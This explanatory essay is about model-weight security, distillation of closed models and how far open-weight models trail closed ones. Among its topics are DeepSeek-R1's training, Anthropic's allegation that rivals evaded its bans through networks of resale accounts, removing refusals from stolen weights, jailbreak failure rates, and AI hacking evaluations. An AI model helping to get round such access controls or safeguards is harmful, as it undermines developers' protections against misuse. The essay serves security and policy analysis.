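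It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it.

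A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, which is a reason to hold every company to the same requirements. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that includes security requirements for model weights.

### What stolen weights give a thief

RAND says that little prevents a malicious actor who has a model's weights from using the model's capabilities without restrictions. It does not call any particular model dangerous or say which security level a given model needs. Nevo told VentureBeat in 2023 that he was worried about models that might exist two years later, not those of the time. He thought the later models could plausibly help someone develop biological weapons.

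RAND's plan also excludes published models. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download, and it advises developers to consider before publishing whether the risks justify controlling access. This answers part of Muffett's objection, but not the critics' harder case, in which one developer keeps a model closed but another has published an equally capable one.

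A thief's one big advantage over someone who downloads an open-weight model is access to the newest capabilities. Both can run their models without monitoring and train away the refusals, but the thief's model is more capable until open models catch up.

Some of the models a thief could take are not available to customers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could use it before these safeguards were ready.

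A thief can also train stolen weights further. The thief might find the base model, which has been pretrained but not yet taught to refuse requests, and train it for other purposes. Brundage suggests this is one case where imitating a model through its public service may not be good enough, so an attacker would still want the weights.

The thief still has to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens of output. At that price, a billion tokens (about 750 million words) would cost less than $5,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford if it found somewhere to run the model. A government that wanted to use the model throughout its army or economy would need an enormous number of chips, which it would not get by stealing the weights. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but an expert might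 work that out from the weights.

Building a successor is much harder because the weights do not come with the data, the training code or the results of failed experiments. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that knowledge is scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone who steals a single model catches up once, and then has to steal again or do the research. They could use the stolen model for some of that research, as Anthropic does with its own models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train future ones.

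Criminals and disgruntled employees seem the most likely to sell the weights or post them online, and SL3 should stop most of them. The expensive upgrade from SL3 to SL5 is aimed at states, which would probably keep the weights to themselves. The upgrade therefore does more to preserve a lead over rival states than to keep a model away from ordinary criminals, though it helps a little against criminals too, because states also lose secrets. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

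## DeepSeek-R1 and the distillation of Claude: capabilities copied without the weights

A competitor can acquire much of what a closed model can do without obtaining its weights. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview but kept its weights and training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a detailed account of its training. R1 did about as well in mathematics as OpenAI's newest version of o1. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers from Claude to train their own models. No one has shown that weights were stolen in either case.

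### What OpenAI revealed about o1

o1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out a long chain of thought in which it tries different approaches and corrects mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this skill to large-scale reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training program reinforces whatever worked. OpenAI also reported impressive results, including a score that would put o1 among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. It described the algorithm only in general terms.

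OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from customers, although they paid for every token of it. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons, including "competitive advantage". A competitor who could read the chain of thought could have trained a model to imitate it.

OpenAI had still given away the valuable knowledge that this approach works. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares such moments to the first four-minute mile, because once one company has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too. Ho had heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. He gives a better documented example from biology. When DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew little more than the outline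 of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had a program that scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, against AlphaFold's 90, using perhaps half as much computing.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

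DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on its own and called the result R1-Zero. The model practised on questions whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned a reward $r_i$ for being correct and for setting out its working in the required format. The training program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

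$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program shifts the weights to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each shift. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no information about how to shift the weights, so the questions have to be hard, but not so hard that the model never answers them correctly.

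R1-Zero got better at reasoning without being shown how. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its own work more often, presumably because answers that included such checks were more often right.

R1-Zero was hard to read, though, and it mixed English with Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

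1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of these began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and another DeepSeek model then rewrote.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 good answers. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.
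4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning. This time, separate models also scored some answers for helpfulness and safety, which no simple program can check.

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 for the December 2024 version of o1. It was also slightly ahead on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, but somewhat behind on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 per cent against 75.7). On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, it was far behind, with 30.1 per cent against 47.0. R1 was therefore close to o1 in subjects where a program can check the answer, and much less close elsewhere. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to use from mainland China.

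DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the base model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* defends DeepSeek's figure of $3 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations for the base model, and estimates that the chips ran at about 23 per cent of a peak speed of $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. That implies

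$$\frac{3 \times 10^{24}}{0.23 \times 1.5 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 2.4 \text{ million chip-hours},$$

or nearly $5 million at the same rental price. Salaries and earlier experiments come on top. Adding reasoning was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model, which very few companies had.

Ho estimates that training the reasoning models R1 and o1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, respectively. The figure for o1 is very uncertain. It rests on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later training added little computing. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek got similar results in mathematics with about a tenth of the computing. Part of the reduction came from better design. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing as DeepSeek's base model and did significantly worse.

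### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* mentions reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a case of distillation.

Guo and colleagues say they pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. But the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so these answers must have come from older models without o1's reasoning.

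DeepSeek also ran a test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, too early for it to have been trained on o1's outputs. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, while the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9 per cent. So a model can learn to reason this way without examples from o1.

R1 looks mainly like a reproduction of OpenAI's idea, perhaps with some indirect help from OpenAI's older models. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which would have been the most useful thing to copy, and DeepSeek's published method works for other people. One researcher told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point. Still, outsiders cannot inspect all the data, so they cannot rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI outputs in the later stages.

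### How distillation works

Distillation takes less ingenuity than reproduction. Researchers call the model that answers the questions the teacher, and the model that trains on its answers the student. In the original form of the method, the student learns from the probability $p_T(v)$ that the teacher gives to every possible next token $v$. The training program adjusts the student's own probabilities $p_S(v)$ to reduce the error

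$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v),$$

where $t$ runs over the positions in the text. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the token $y_t$ that the teacher actually chose, so the error becomes

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t).$$

This second version is ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by somebody else's model. The student learns less from each token because the text shows that the teacher's output was "Paris" but not how much probability the teacher gave "Lyon". Strictly speaking, this is not distillation, but most people now use the word for both versions.

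DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. Ho describes this as distillation from the full probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe fine-tuning on finished answers. The results are therefore more relevant to what a customer of a closed model could do, except that the examples included R1's complete reasoning. The table compares the percentage scores of R1 and the students that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen models.

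| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest student keeps most of R1's ability with about a twentieth of its parameters. Scores fall as the students get smaller, but much faster on some benchmarks than on others. The smallest student solves 84 per cent of MATH-500 problems, more than GPT-4o, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Anyone who judged it by MATH-500 alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had learned.

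DeepSeek also gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any examples from R1. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, against 72.6 per cent for the version trained on R1's examples. At this size, learning from R1 worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues still expect that going beyond existing abilities will take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

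### Anthropic's accusation

DeepSeek was free to distil its own model, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that three Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

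| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

Since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic gives a prompt asking for careful data analysis as an example of a request that looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

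DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. This gets around hidden reasoning, because a model can learn from a plausible reconstruction even if it differs from Claude's original reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

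Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders have not seen most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls on chips that it says distillation undermines. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. (Moonshot faced similar accusations again over Kimi K3.)

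Even if every number is right, it is hard to say how much the companies gained. Ho uses AI researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion that an exchange might contain 10,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its students. Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, however, equal less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples in its own distillation set, so they probably explain little of the company's general progress. Anthropic's claim that the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models is therefore more plausible for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

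Anthropic also warns that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The warning is correct but incomplete, because publishing any model's weights has much the same effect. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreak prompts, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time on its own and 4.3 per cent of the time behind the company's separate risk-control system. People who download R1 get the model without that system, whether or not DeepSeek distilled a rival's model to make it.

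### Can copying close a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Ho asks whether companies with less computing can keep up by using it more efficiently. They could invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

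Ho doubts that followers can out-invent the leaders, because testing an idea properly takes a lot of computing and the leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of chips does push companies such as DeepSeek towards ideas that save computing, such as its method of comparing answers within a group, but reasoning models came from OpenAI.

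Reproduction saves followers some research but takes time. A company that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leaders worked on the next one. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish everything.

Ho finds training on the leaders' outputs more promising because it mostly benefits those who are behind, but his evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time, although other tests show larger differences. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold when the student model has to be good at many things, and by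 much more when it only has to do well on a narrow test. A fourfold reduction would shrink a tenfold gap in computing to 2.5-fold. He concludes that followers probably cannot make up the whole difference, though he does not rule it out.

Ho reports another reason for doubt, from Lambert. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model normally needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. A student that only reads a teacher's successful answers gets little practice in noticing and fixing its own errors. Distillation did beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's experiment, but that experiment used a fairly small model and mostly tested mathematics, science and short coding problems. An agent that works on software for hours meets many more situations that no teacher has demonstrated.

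A rival's model can help with the reinforcement learning too. Anthropic says that companies also used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. A follower would still have to build the practice environments and pay for the training, but it could spend less on people to write and grade the tasks.

Ho's analysis of who can compete at the frontier is fairly reassuring for the leaders, but less so about misuse, because a follower can publish a dangerous model without catching up with the newest one. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a company with a fixed budget would have to wait about 16 months for better algorithms to bring a fourfold saving. Distillation might provide the same saving as soon as a suitable teacher model is on sale. This comparison is rough because Ho's savings figures are guesses and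 may not apply to every skill.

### Staff, papers, trade secrets and pieces of the model

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Ho mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI and from universities to the large American companies. Even without copying any documents, these researchers can save a new employer months because they know which experiments failed. Published papers spread methods more widely still, and DeepSeek's paper also lists approaches that did not work.

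Some people do take documents. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he began stealing in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai, and IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) says he promoted its ability to replicate Google's technology for use in China.

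In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies and investment funds linked to him.

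The stolen documents dealt with the machinery for training models, so they would be most useful to a company that wanted to build its own, but they could not give anyone a working model. A company can lose this kind of secret however well it protects its weights. The case also shows how slowly the law responds, since prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and several generations of models had been released and replaced by the time he was sentenced.

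It is even possible to learn some of a model's actual weights without breaking into the server. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed they could recover one complete layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public service, for less than $20. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack. One layer is useless without the rest, so nobody could have used it to run a copy of the model.

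### What locking the weights does against each route

Guarding o1's weights did not stop DeepSeek from reproducing its reasoning ability. If a thief had published o1-preview's weights on the day it came out, the public would have had that level of mathematical ability about four months before R1, so guarding the weights delayed public access by about four months at most. OpenAI could slow reproduction by saying less about its methods, and hiding the chain of thought probably helped, but it could hardly sell a reasoning model without revealing that reasoning models work.

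To prevent distillation, a company has to guard its service as well as its model weights. Anthropic says it now looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, shares what it finds with other companies, checks some groups of customers more strictly and is trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training. RAND's plan suggests limiting how many requests one account can make, but 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop many ordinary customers. Ho points out that a company could instead offer its best model only to selected customers, but it would then give up much of the revenue that paid for the model.

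Some measures that protect weights from employees, such as access logs and restricted computers, can also protect designs and training code. They protect these less well because many engineers need to read the code every day.

Guarding a model's weights still makes it expensive for others to match the model. DeepSeek needed a skilled team and a base model that cost millions of dollars to match o1 in mathematics, and R1 remained well behind o1 in factual knowledge. Criminals could perhaps run stolen weights, but they could not do what DeepSeek did. They have to wait until a capable company publishes its weights, as DeepSeek did when it released R1 as a free download.

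## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How long criminals have to wait for a free copy of a capability depends on the lag between a closed model reaching that capability and the first open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten, mostly because people test different things and measure the lag in different ways.

### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, choose a test and a score $x$, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to score at least $x$, and subtract the release dates:

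$$\text{lag}(x) = t_{\text{open}}(x) - t_{\text{closed}}(x)$$

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first closed model to reach a given score and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach it, the lag for that score is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight release a closed model that did at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis first became publicly available. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day of its release, R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every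 day until somebody publishes a better open model. An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over release days.

These lags are backward-looking, meaning they show how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model is now. A company that has just finished a new model would rather know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match that model, but nobody can measure this until they have matched it.

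### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. The index assumes that each model has one underlying ability $C$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

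$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The extra month is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the second average covers only five months, compared with nearly three years for the first.

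The four-month lag also depends on a generous rule for when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random redraws of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

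*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found a lag of about six months. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading closed models improve. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November. The best score in Epoch AI's May data was 159, for a version of GPT-5.5 released in April. The record therefore rose about 15 points in six and a half months, or 2.3 points a month. At this rate, closed models gain 8 points in about three and a half months. If they improve faster, the lag in months can shrink even if open models come no closer in ability.

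### Hacking

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap combines two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from the 70 short tasks on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. Only eight of these require an expert with at least ten years of experience, so the tasks measure ordinary hacking skills better than the rarest ones.

The higher figure comes from simulated break-ins. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep up a long plan. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than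 well-defended real ones, because nobody is defending them and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

A full run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its day. Repeated attempts help little if a model keeps getting stuck in the same place.

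AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat in hacking. GLM-5.2 also performed level with Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, in CAISI's tests, and this supports the lower end of the newer range.

Later measurements are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's October 2026 result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that models similar to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks arrived within five months of its announcement.

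The most recent test is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October but its weights only in November, so the lag was about four months for the model and five for the weights. The lag for the weights matters more for misuse, because Moonshot could monitor its customers until November. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become better at hacking.

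### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag behind even a single closed model can vary widely with the choice of test. On some benchmarks, R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used their own set of reasoning tests and found that open models did not match it for 8.5 months, until DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems solved by writing code. Several Chinese models had caught up with DeepSeek's by then, but none had gone further.

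Training for the test probably explains part of the difference. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's own questions from the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the LessWrong forum, looks for this effect in 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It sets threshold scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. Across about 110 such comparisons, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

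CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The table gives percentage scores, measured with every model's built-in refusals active but the closed models' additional safeguards switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
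| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics and science tests are too easy to separate these models. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points behind on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI has never published the PortBench tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training for public tests cannot explain the whole difference, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public. Some of the gap may appear because the tasks are harder.

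The estimate of 8 to 10 months may be too high for other reasons. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosts to keep the questions away from the developers, and a host with a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could have helped OpenAI's models reach the thresholds early.

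The LessWrong analysis also counts differently from Raschka. A new open model usually crosses several thresholds at once. Raschka uses only the model's final score, which closed models reached most recently, whereas the analysis also counts lower thresholds that closed models may have crossed long before. One of its comparisons gives a lag of ten months for Kimi K2.5, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier overall. Raschka's method measures how old the best open model's abilities are, while *How far behind are open models?* comes closer to measuring how long the public waited for each new ability.

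The lag also depends on the subject tested, as Kimi K3 shows. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but scaling01 points out that none of them tested hacking or work with very long texts, and that 24 were about vision or agents. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. scaling01 put K3 about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

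Small differences in ability matter more on long tasks. The research organisation METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind, and that the limit for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about

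$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. Nobody would notice this on a job that takes an hour. On a break-in that takes 20 hours, it could decide whether a model finishes alone or, like GLM-5.2, gets stuck partway.

All these studies date closed models from their release, but a company may have been using a model for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap because its index covers only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

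### How long until open models reach today's frontier?

The forward-looking lag equals the backward-looking one only if open and closed models improve at the same rate. Suppose closed models are $G$ points ahead on some index and gain $u$ points a month, while open models gain $v$. Closed models were at the open models' present level $G/u$ months ago (the backward-looking lag), and open models will reach the closed models' present level in $G/v$ months (the forward-looking lag). scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index, excluding Mythos Preview, was rising by 18.1 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. At those rates, an 8-point gap means a backward-looking lag of 5.3 months and a forward-looking lag of 7.0 months.

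The difference grows after a big jump at the frontier. In July 2026 scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months from April to match Mythos Preview's estimated score on Epoch's index, or a little under 9 if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its own faster trend. This now looks somewhat pessimistic about open models. scaling01 considered Claude Fable 5 about as able as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by early November, seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. (Raschka uses a different index, so this is only a rough check.)

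Forecasts that open models will soon catch up completely have not done well either. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended a trend line on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on that day. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured the lag at 93 days.

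It is unclear which side is improving faster. scaling01's trend lines on Epoch's index show closed models pulling ahead. But Mozilla reports that the length of the METR tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open models would eventually catch up.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, widening when one company finds a new way to improve models and narrowing as the others work out what it did. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. Two cases are too few to show that open models are catching up faster each time. But if Cloutier and colleagues are right about the cycles, the gap is widest just after a breakthrough, when the weights are also most worth stealing.

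### What preventing a theft gains in time

We can use these measurements to estimate the extra time the public gains when a company prevents a theft. If a thief would have stolen the weights and immediately posted them $s$ months after the company finished its model, and an open-weight model matches the closed one $L$ months after that same finish date, the gain is $L - s$ months.

With $s = 1$, we first assume that the company releases its model as soon as it is finished. If the lag is 4 months, as in Epoch's general index, the theft brings access forward by 3 months. If the lag is 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's range for hacking, the theft brings access forward by 5.5 months.

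Suppose the company uses the model internally for two months before releasing it. The published lags start at release, so the open-weight match arrives at month 6 or 8.5, two months later than if the company had released the model immediately. A thief who breaks in at month 1 steals an unreleased model.

| Lag after release | Released at once | Released after two months of internal use |
|---|---|---|
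| 4 months | 4 − 1 = 3 months | 6 − 1 = 5 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 months | 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 months |

Two months is a moderate assumption for the delay between training and release. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They estimate that Anthropic finished Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable 5.

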